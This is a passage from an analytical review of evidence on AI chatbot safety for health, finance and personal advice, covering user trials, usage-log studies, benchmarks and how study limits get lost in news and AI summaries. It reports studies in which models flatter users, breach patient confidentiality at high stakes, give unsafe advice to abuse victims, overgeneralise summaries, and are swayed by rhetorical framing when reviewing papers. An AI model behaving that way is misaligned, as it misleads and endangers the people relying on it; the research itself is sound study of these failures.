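An earlier experiment, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, fits this explanation. Members of the public judged how urgently a patient needed care before and after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada but stayed at about 54 per cent with ChatGPT. When participants started with a wrong answer and Ada gave them the right one, they adopted it only 37 per cent of the time.

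Users with medical training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for students without it. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of suggestions, and the Oxford participants went wrong on both. The result shows that some people can use a model's knowledge, but it is weak evidence about patients.

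*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), the largest recent study, tested how much chatbot design matters. It offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the two structured chatbots as more comprehensive than those with a minimally instructed one, and users of the structured chatbots more often felt prepared. Safety ratings were similarly high for all three. The study can't show whether users needed a chatbot at all, because every group had one, or whether their appointments went better, because they answered the survey immediately after the conversation.

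Real patients have also used a Google chatbot under supervision. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 chats is compatible with a true rate of safety stops of up to about 3 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and people using a chatbot at home don't have a doctor watching to protect them.

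### One answer, different users

The Oxford trial varied who used the model. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) kept the model's answer the same and varied what the grader knew about the person receiving it. Advice to skip breakfast, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who has just injected insulin.

The team drew on Reddit posts to write 48 questions on health and personal finance, with no personal details, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals experienced in healthcare or financial advice then invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account debt, isolation, chronic illness and similar problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for one of the invented users.

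| User the grader had in mind | Approximate safety score |
|---|---|
| Generic user | 5 (safe) |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 for health, 5 for finance |
| High vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

People might avoid the problem by telling the chatbot about themselves. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score given by a grader who knew nothing about them. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same.

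The direction of these results is more credible than their size. No experts checked the autograder's scores, and a grader given details of a user's debts and illnesses may score any advice lower. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that medical answers can appear more or less safe depending on whether the grader is a human or a model from the same company as the one being graded. In Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, an OpenAI model graded another OpenAI model, but the pattern was the same for Anthropic's and Google's models, so a grader's bias towards its own company's models can't explain it.

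Nobody acted on the advice, and each model could send only one message. A chatbot that asked about insulin before it recommended skipping breakfast might close much of the gap.

### The case for testing with people

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that tests of isolated answers have three faults. They miss harmful behaviour that emerges only after several messages, or that consists of a pattern in which no single reply looks wrong. They assume one standard user, although models respond differently to different people. They also can't show how a reply affected the user, a problem that Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on manipulation illustrated.

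They recommend interactive evaluations, which follow a conversation as it develops, measure its effect on users, or both. A researcher would start from what users want, specify how the model's behaviour might affect them, and then choose between chat logs, experiments and simulated users. (Their definition covers realistic simulations, but in the rest of this discussion the term means tests with real people.)

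The Oxford trial strengthens their case because the model-only score was misleading even for a single consultation, without a long relationship between the user and the chatbot. The lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues also found that a model gave different advice in conversation than when asked directly. Still, a study that involves people may not measure what matters. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments and surveys on symptom checking mostly recorded what people intended to do, not what they did.

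Badly run trials can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern validity: whether the trial measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), whether its results hold in other settings (external validity), whether access to AI caused the difference, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is that others should be able to check and repeat the work.

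Some of the guidelines address problems specific to AI, such as members of a control group secretly using a chatbot or a company updating the model halfway through the trial. The framework also sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05. The Oxford finding on naming conditions meets this threshold, but the tentative finding that GPT-4o's users judged their cases to be more urgent (p = 0.023) does not.

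The framework's most practical part is a template for stating a result, which requires the population, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. The Oxford result would read roughly as follows: among British adults judging ten written cases in one session, assignment to one of three 2024 chatbots multiplied the odds of naming a relevant condition by 0.57 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.69), compared with using their usual sources. Applying this result to sick people or to current models would require more evidence. The framework's authors acknowledge that it is untested and that some teams will find it demanding.

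### What model-only tests do well

Defenders of model-only tests point out that they are cheap, repeatable and good for comparing models. A single trial with real users can also be fairly cheap. The Oxford team paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks, though the £3,000 excludes the doctors' time and the software. Comparing many models this way is harder, because a trial of that design needs about 300 new people for each one. It is also slower. Researchers can run a benchmark on 50 models the day they appear, while the Oxford results came out in February 2026, some 16 months after the last participant finished.

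One advantage of simulated users is repeatability. People differ, so a trial needs many of them to separate differences between models from chance differences between groups of users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in diagnosis, uses the same simulated patient for nine models so that the patient can't account for differences between the models. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also keeps its simulated user's model and instructions fixed.

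However, the Oxford researchers also used one simulated patient throughout, for the same reason, and it predicted the human results poorly. An unrealistic patient distorts a comparison if it helps or hinders some models more than others. A model that is good at asking follow-up questions gains no advantage when the patient volunteers everything, so the test may hide the skill that real users need.

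Models can rank differently when people use them than when they are tested alone. GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 by 16 percentage points at choosing the level of care, but their users differed by at most about four points. When tested alone, Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions, but it was the best in conversation with users, though that lead may be due to chance. A large lead on a benchmark can therefore almost vanish, but three models are too few to show that rankings usually fail to carry over.

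A model-only test works best when the claim is about the model. It can show that a new version has lost knowledge the old one had, or that a model lacks knowledge its users would need. Ibrahim and colleagues accept a wider role for such tests once experiments with people have shown that a model's behaviour affects them. Researchers could then count the behaviour with little effort, as doctors use a validated surrogate measure in place of a health outcome, although they would have to recheck the link between the behaviour and its effect as models and users change.

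### Which way the errors run

Model-only tests can make AI look safer than it is, as the Oxford trial suggests, but they can also exaggerate danger. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could manage at home. The 51.6 per cent comes from only four written cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health was told to choose an answer from A to D and not to ask follow-up questions.

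In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave other models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two answer formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it in the letter format but always did in its own words, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

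But free-text answers did not always score better. On the original four emergencies, six models recommended too little care in 17 per cent of answers in the original format and 50 per cent in free text. In all the free-text failures, the models advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less than emergency care. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further sign was present. A real patient could have checked for the sign and replied, but the test ended after one message.

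The likely direction of an error depends on the design:

| Feature of the test | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The prompt describes the case completely and clearly | Understates harm, because users leave things out |
| The model must choose a letter and can't ask questions | Overstates harm if the model would have recommended the right care in its own words |
| The grader imagines an average user | Understates harm to vulnerable people and may slightly overstate it for others |
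| The test ends after one message | Understates harm if the model would later give way, overstates it if the model would have asked a useful question |
| The simulated user is cooperative | Understates harm from users who resist advice |
| The simulated user tries to provoke failures | Overstates how often they occur in ordinary use |
| Every wrong answer counts as an injury | Overstates harm, because people ignore some bad advice |
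| Nobody measures how people manage without AI | Overstates the harm that AI adds |

In the experiment with Ada, participants who started with the right answer kept it in 21 of 29 cases (72 per cent) when the app contradicted them. In the Oxford trial, the models alone chose the wrong level of care in 44 per cent of cases, which was less often than people using a search engine.

Researchers may also be testing a different system from the one the public uses. They usually reach a model through a programming interface, while the public uses an app with its own instructions, tools and safeguards. These differences could make the answer to the same health question better or worse, so *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares the interface with the app for OpenAI's models.

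These errors don't predictably cancel out. A test with complete descriptions and forced choices could overstate the danger for a healthy user who would have answered a follow-up question. It could also understate the danger for a frightened user who never mentions the stiff neck. Correcting the overall figure would require knowing how many users of each kind ask a chatbot such questions.

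## Do high-stakes questions stay out when a study leaves them out?

Leaving medicine out of a study's test prompts doesn't stop people from asking the finished product about it. Records of use show how often they raise serious subjects. For the guidance study behind the earlier estimate of expected harm, Anthropic drew a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified about 6 per cent of these as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

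Health made up 27 per cent of these guidance conversations with Claude, and personal finance 11 per cent. A study of personal advice that excluded both would miss at least 38 per cent of the conversations, before counting law, for which Anthropic gives no share. These figures probably understate how often such subjects arise, because the classifier excluded requests for facts. Someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller may be about to take the tablets, but the question wouldn't be counted.

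Anthropic found many high-stakes questions, including ones about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. It reports that Claude acknowledged its limits in these conversations and recommended human help. But some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so telling them to see one does little to protect them. Anthropic does not say how many people were in this position. It reports that 22 per cent of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

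The study also shows that a behaviour can be most common in subjects that researchers don't usually exclude. An autograder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, which few scope statements mention. The autograder didn't check for mistakes, so a conversation in which Claude frankly stated the wrong dose of a medicine could still have passed.

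Health questions are also routine on ChatGPT. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete chat histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 (7.7 per cent) concerned health, and roughly a third of those were about symptoms or the care of a particular condition. The participants came from a crowdworking website and don't represent their countries, but they asked these questions for their own reasons, mostly before they were invited to the study.

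### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Records of use can also hint at what happened to people afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values.

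A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened. Suppose a user describes a quarrel and Claude replies that her partner is manipulative. A researcher would have to know what the partner is like to tell whether the reply misled her, and what she did next to tell whether it harmed her. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have these effects. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls patients' access to medicines and much of what they understand about their health. This creates the same potential, but most patients come to no harm because doctors usually act in their interests.

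One model screened out conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as coding help, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information as severe. In a medical example from Anthropic's summary of the research, a user with common symptoms fears having a rare disease. The rating is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats.

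Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. The next table shows how the rates varied by subject, according to the description of the charts in Anthropic's summary. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for the first three subjects, at about 8, 5 and 5 per cent.)

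| Subject | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that disempowerment had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 0.57% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | 0.65% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 0.34% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| Software development | near 0% | under 0.1% |

A study that left out health, law and finance as too sensitive, but kept relationships as an everyday subject, would still have included the subject with the most disempowerment potential. The ratings don't measure the size of any loss, though, and one bad decision about a pension could do more harm than a hundred regretted text messages, so relationships aren't necessarily the most dangerous subject.

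The right-hand column comes closer to harm because it counts conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, or regretted something they had done with Claude's help. Across all subjects, the autograder found signs of a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and signs of a regretted action in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Some who had adopted false beliefs appeared to have ended relationships or lost money.

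Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. But errors by the autograder could make them too high. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. Severe cases are also so rare that a few false alarms could greatly inflate their rate. If the autograder had wrongly labelled just 1 in 2,000 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, those errors would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it found. The study is good evidence that such conversations occur, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

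Users were poor at spotting the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. One would expect this of people who don't know they have been misled, so a company could not detect this kind of harm by counting complaints. The sample is not representative, because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

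### Do the stakes belong to the topic or the person?

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much they can lift after six weeks away from the gym. One has been travelling and the other has had abdominal surgery. A researcher who sorts prompts by topic would file both under fitness and probably treat them as low-stakes. If the chatbot tells both people to start with most of the weight they used to lift, the traveller may be sore for a day or two, but the patient could be seriously injured.

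Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's chat histories show how much this can matter. They had an autograder score the answers in each health conversation on the seven-point safety scale that Kempermann and colleagues had tried on invented users. It scored the answers twice, first without the user's history and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. Without the profile, about one in five conversations contained an answer rated at least somewhat unsafe. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. The profile also moved fitness from among the safest-looking kinds of health question to among the riskiest.

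No clinician checked these scores, and, as in the experiment with invented users, the profile may have made the autograder harsher. If ChatGPT had no access to earlier conversations, the profile may also contain details that it could not see when it answered. But a user's history may not show the danger when the question is about somebody else. A healthy mother's profile, for example, wouldn't show that her baby was born prematurely. In Nigeria, 11 per cent of women's health conversations concerned a dependant, such as a child, compared with 1 per cent of men's.

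The same problem arises outside health. For *HelpBench* (2026), Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues adapted 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security from Reddit posts and put each to 18 models five times. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, and an autograder applied it. The average score was 82 per cent, but 14 per cent of answers scored below 65 per cent. The paper rounds this to "one in ten", though it is closer to one in seven.

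The most serious failures concerned people at risk, such as victims of domestic abuse. When asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that its sudden disappearance could provoke an abuser to violence. The same instructions would be good advice for someone who got the spyware from a dubious download. One model suggested that a person hiding from an abuser wear a disguise to go shopping. Not every low score indicates danger, because the marking schemes also covered tone and clarity. The topic of a question also did not indicate where the dangerous answers were. Questions about scams, where people can lose a lot of money, had the highest average score of the nine topics, at 88 per cent.

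Legislators have to decide which uses of AI are high-risk without knowing each user. According to Kempermann and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act designates particular uses as high-risk and sets obligations based on a system's intended purpose and context of use. This is a reasonable basis for a law, since a company can know what it built a product for without knowing every customer's medical history. The same language model could then be subject to different obligations in a hospital's triage system and in a general chatbot, even if patients asked both the same question.

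People don't use products only for their intended purposes. Anthropic writes that Claude is "not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care", but the same study found that health was the most common subject on which people sought its guidance. Like a scope statement, that statement describes what the maker intended. It may affect who is responsible when something goes wrong, but it doesn't make questions about medication doses any less serious.

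Researchers can define high stakes by consequences rather than by topic, as Luettgau and colleagues did in the British trial of personal advice. On this definition, an argument with a landlord might be high-stakes and a question about cough sweets low-stakes, even though the first is about housing and the second about health. "We excluded prompts where a wrong answer could cause irreversible damage" is a more informative scope statement than "we excluded medicine". It is also harder to apply, because researchers have to decide whose circumstances to imagine.

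### Does behaviour carry over from ordinary to serious topics?

Several teams have tested models at different levels of risk, and their results don't support any simple rule for how the stakes affect behaviour. If models behaved the same way whatever the stakes, leaving out serious topics would matter less, because researchers could measure sycophancy in conversations about hobbies and assume a similar rate in conversations about chemotherapy.

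Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had simulated users argue with five models in increasingly emotional conversations, on subjects ranging from harmless topics to serious crime. An autograder scored the models' tone, empathy, ethical guidance and engagement out of ten. Deng and colleagues report that scores fell most sharply for serious crime. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, averaged 7.0 overall but 5.8 for serious crime, and a version of it trained to be more empathetic averaged 7.0 and 6.3. The other three models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, averaged 7.8 on both. The decline may therefore be limited to one small model and its variant, and all five models are now old. Conversations about serious crime also don't necessarily involve a serious risk to the user.

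Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested sycophancy in eight much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user sent each model five messages and pressed it to agree with something the evidence didn't support. The scenarios covered six domains, one of which combined health, finance and law, and three levels of severity, from trivial to serious or irreversible. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of scenarios. Sycophancy was most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology. Severity made very little difference.

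This seems to suggest that the rates narrow studies measure on trivial matters are roughly right for grave ones, but Pulipaka and colleagues changed two things at once. In the more severe scenarios, the user also pressed harder, and pressure appears to increase sycophancy. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they did not. If persistence raised the rate in the severe scenarios, the higher stakes may have offset the increase by making the models more careful, leaving the rate flat.

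How the team chose its scenarios could also have hidden a difference. It wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a trial model failed on only one, kept that one. The team did this at every level of severity, which may have brought the trivial and serious scenarios closer in difficulty.

A cleaner comparison changes only the stakes. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) came close to this with 144 scenarios in medicine, law, finance and national security. They wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions to which the same professional rule applied, then checked whether 12 models recommended what the rule required. The models did so 93.7 per cent of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low. On average, a study restricted to low-stakes cases would have underestimated how often these models made the required recommendation in high-stakes ones.

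The average conceals large differences in both directions:

| Rule in medicine | Model | Followed at low stakes | Followed at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest with the patient | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% | 100% |
| Keep the patient's information confidential | Gemma 3 27B | 92.5% | 30.0% |

Ten of the 12 models were worse at keeping medical confidences when the stakes were high, though the cases were extreme. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models become more inclined to disclose information as a situation becomes more serious. This helps them follow a rule to tell patients about mistakes but makes them worse at keeping secrets. Even within medicine, then, leaving out serious cases can make models look better or worse than they are, depending on the behaviour, so researchers can't correct for the omission by adding a fixed margin.

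Some of the gaps may be artefacts of the grading. Three autograders voted on each answer, and in one group of national-security scenarios their combined verdict showed a gap of 78 points between high and low stakes, but one of the three alone showed no gap. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios either. The overall difference of about ten points is more reliable, since each autograder showed it separately.

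Adding a few medical questions to a study would not solve the problem, because behaviour also varies within medicine. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines sycophancy on 500 medical questions. With a single message from the user, the odds of sycophancy varied 67-fold between questions but only 3.2-fold between models. Models gave in on 16.6 per cent of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8 to 5.5 per cent in the other four categories. Choosing questions from an unrepresentative category could therefore distort a study's estimate for medicine more than choosing an unrepresentative model.

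A study that covers only high-stakes topics can't show whether behaviour carries over to them from ordinary ones. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the same probability as either a gain or a loss. For example, an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive can also be described as one that kills 10 per cent. Rewording changed the category of the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases, though models mostly became more or less certain and seldom reversed their advice. Anyone facing such a decision therefore has reason to ask the question both ways. But the models might be just as inconsistent about which film to watch, so the result doesn't show that high stakes make them less reliable. *HelpBench* has the same gap, since all of its questions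 concern digital safety.

After finding that relationship conversations contained the most sycophancy in absolute terms, Anthropic wrote artificial ones in which users pushed back in the ways that had made Claude give in, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. The new models were less sycophantic than their predecessors, both about relationships and across the other domains.

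If the training on relationships caused the improvement elsewhere, sycophancy in different domains would seem to have a common source, and researchers could learn something about the other domains by measuring it in one. Anthropic describes the improvement as having "generalized" across domains, but acknowledges that it cannot say how much the new training data contributed. It had no otherwise identical model without the relationship training for comparison, so any other change between the versions could explain the improvement. The test may also have favoured the new models, because it consisted of conversations in which the older ones had already failed. Even if sycophancy has a common source, its rate can still vary by domain, since it was 9 per cent overall but 38 per cent on spirituality.

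A team that can't afford a full medical study could test whether its result carries over to high-stakes questions. It could write a second version of a few dozen of its ordinary prompts, in which the user makes the same mistake with the same persistence, but acting on it would do serious damage. For example, the user might insist in both versions that two cleaning products are safe to mix, when the mixture leaves streaks in the ordinary version and gives off a poisonous gas in the other. An expert would need to confirm the facts in perhaps 50 prompts instead of several thousand. If the model gave in equally often in both versions, the team would have some evidence that its main result applies to more serious questions. Otherwise, the scope statement could report how much the rate rose or fell.

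## Do readers and reviewers heed a statement of limits?

A scope statement is useful only if authors are willing to write it and the people who use the result learn of it. Authors may fear that modest claims will keep their paper from being published. Press officers, journalists and chatbots then condense the paper and can easily leave out the limits.

### Do reviewers penalise modest claims?

Researchers worry that reviewers will hold a statement of limits against a paper. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed machine learning researchers and found a perceived stigma around disclosing limitations. They cite similar fears in biomedicine, where authors believe that too much openness can reduce a paper's chance of acceptance to zero. This is evidence of what authors expect, and it doesn't show how reviewers actually respond.

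Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, with 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper in 12 ways, changing one feature of the presentation in one direction each time. For scope, the models framed the findings either more broadly, within what the evidence supported, or more narrowly, tied to the settings tested. They were told to preserve the methods, results and limits of the evidence.

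Five AI reviewers then rated the original and rewritten papers without being told how a paper had been rewritten. The researchers compared each reviewer's rating of a rewritten paper with the same reviewer's rating of the original under the same instructions, so differences in quality between papers could not explain the results.

Narrower framing lowered the overall rating by an average of 0.29 points, on a scale that runs up to 10, and broader framing raised it by 0.14. Novelty claims and the presentation of evidence had larger effects. Bolder novelty claims raised the rating by 0.19 points and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35, while playing the evidence up or down moved it by about 0.3 in either direction. Even the 0.43-point gap between broad and narrow framing can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. The share of ratings of 6 or more, which the team treated as a weak recommendation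 to accept, was nine percentage points higher for the broad versions.

Stricter instructions didn't remove the penalty for narrow framing. When the team told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence and not to reward presentation for its own sake, ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but narrow framing still lowered ratings by 0.31 points. The choice of reviewer made more difference. GPT-5.5 rated the narrow versions only about 0.01 points lower on average, so AI reviewers don't necessarily penalise narrow framing.

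Part of the penalty might be deserved. Narrow framing mainly lowered ratings for a paper's contribution, and a finding that holds in fewer settings is a smaller contribution. But both versions were meant to present the same evidence, so a reviewer who judged that evidence should have reached the same view of how widely the finding applied. Some narrow versions may also have lost substance that the automatic checks missed, because they covered citations, code and similar elements but not meaning.

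The experiment gives authors who expect an AI reviewer a reason to describe their findings as broadly as they can defend. It does not show how human reviewers behave, since no person rated a rewritten paper and the human ratings served only to select and group the papers. It also does not show how much a candid limitations section would lower a paper's rating, because the models changed the framing of the whole paper.

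### Caveats between the paper and the news

The best evidence on what happens to a study's limits after publication comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, the papers they described, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported only a correlation between stress and drinking wine, a story that said wine causes stress was exaggerated.

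| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study is observational, and press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings, so the table does not prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. But universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating, because exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to receive coverage.

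In a later trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested whether adding caveats to press releases would change the news. They randomly assigned 312 releases from nine British press offices to four groups. For one group they suggested adding a sentence about what the study's design could show, such as a warning that an observational study could not show that wine caused the extra cancers. For another they suggested matching the main claims to the evidence, for instance by writing "may increase" instead of "increases". A third group received both suggestions, and for the control group they suggested only replacing a word with a synonym. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

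Of the news stories based on releases assigned a caveat, 15 per cent contained one, compared with 10 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was much larger when the releases were sorted by whether they actually contained a caveat. Caveats appeared in 20 per cent of the stories based on releases that had one, and in under 1 per cent of the rest.

The second comparison is not randomised, and press offices that add caveats may differ in other ways. But the randomised comparison was weak, because press offices rejected many suggestions and wrote some caveats unprompted. About 40 per cent of releases in the caveat groups contained a caveat, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. If a fifth of news stories repeat a release's caveat, this 23-point gap should produce a gap of about five points in the news. The trial found a gap of about that size, which it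 could not distinguish from chance.

These results are only modestly encouraging for authors. Journalists almost never added a caveat that the release lacked, and when a release did contain one, four out of five stories left it out. However, caveats did not noticeably reduce coverage. Of the releases assigned a caveat, 53 per cent made the news, compared with 56 per cent of the others. The caveats in the trial concerned cause and effect, and journalists might treat a caveat such as "the researchers did not measure harm" differently.

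### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about research from a chatbot's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They checked whether each summary stated the results more broadly than the original by omitting the number or group of people studied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses and the time period.

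For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

Most models drew broad conclusions more often when they were asked to be accurate. A broad conclusion appeared in 20 per cent of the medical abstracts, but in 65 per cent of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told it not to introduce inaccuracies, the figure rose to 80 per cent. The Claude models were an exception, because their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

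The measure is strict, counting a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader claim even where the evidence would justify the present tense. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. The study also compared statements of results and did not test whether a model asked about a paper would mention its limitations section.

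In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. They worded each conclusion as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge. Laypeople thought the general statements applied to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. The chatbots' ratings were higher still, although the researchers had expected them to be lower than the laypeople's.

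Behavioural studies of AI often contain sentences like "chatbots flatter their users". A reader may take this to cover every chatbot on every subject when the researcher meant only the 11 models in the experiment. A limitations section can correct the misreading only for those who read it.

A chatbot may not reach the statement of limits either, since it often has access only to the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, it rated the result as more strongly expressed in the abstract than in the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher, but it tentatively suggests that authors should put their most important limit in the abstract.

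### How one word went missing

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations shows how news coverage can lose a stated limit. They mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, not disempowerment itself. In its published summary, Anthropic explains that the researchers "cannot directly confirm harm" and repeats the point in the last paragraph. But it also remarks that, with so many users, even a very low rate "affects a substantial number of people". A hurried reader could easily assume those people were harmed.

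News outlets handled the distinction between potential and confirmed harm differently. The Decoder kept the word "potential" next to each rate, although its headline was about emotional dependency. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported "signs of reality distortion" in one chat in 1,300, which makes the distortion sound like something the researchers had observed. But the article ended its discussion of the study by explaining that the analysis captured potential harms, not confirmed outcomes.

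Constellation Research dropped the word altogether and reported that disempowerment itself, in which a user's judgement is "fundamentally compromised", occurs in roughly one conversation in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Those figures measured the risk of disempowerment, not how often it happened. The study did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted, coincidentally at rates within the same range. But those are different measurements, with their own uncertainties, and the article does not mention them.

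Tech Digest went further and reported that users are "increasingly likely" to follow Claude's advice over their own instincts, which the study did not measure. The study found that, among conversations users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not say why, but suggested that the kinds of people who give ratings, or the conversations they rate, may have changed.

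The four articles show that a limit expressed in a single word, such as "potential", is easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it. A sentence such as "we do not know how many of these users were misled" is harder to reverse by accident. Four articles are too few to show how often journalists drop a limit.

### A headline about life advice

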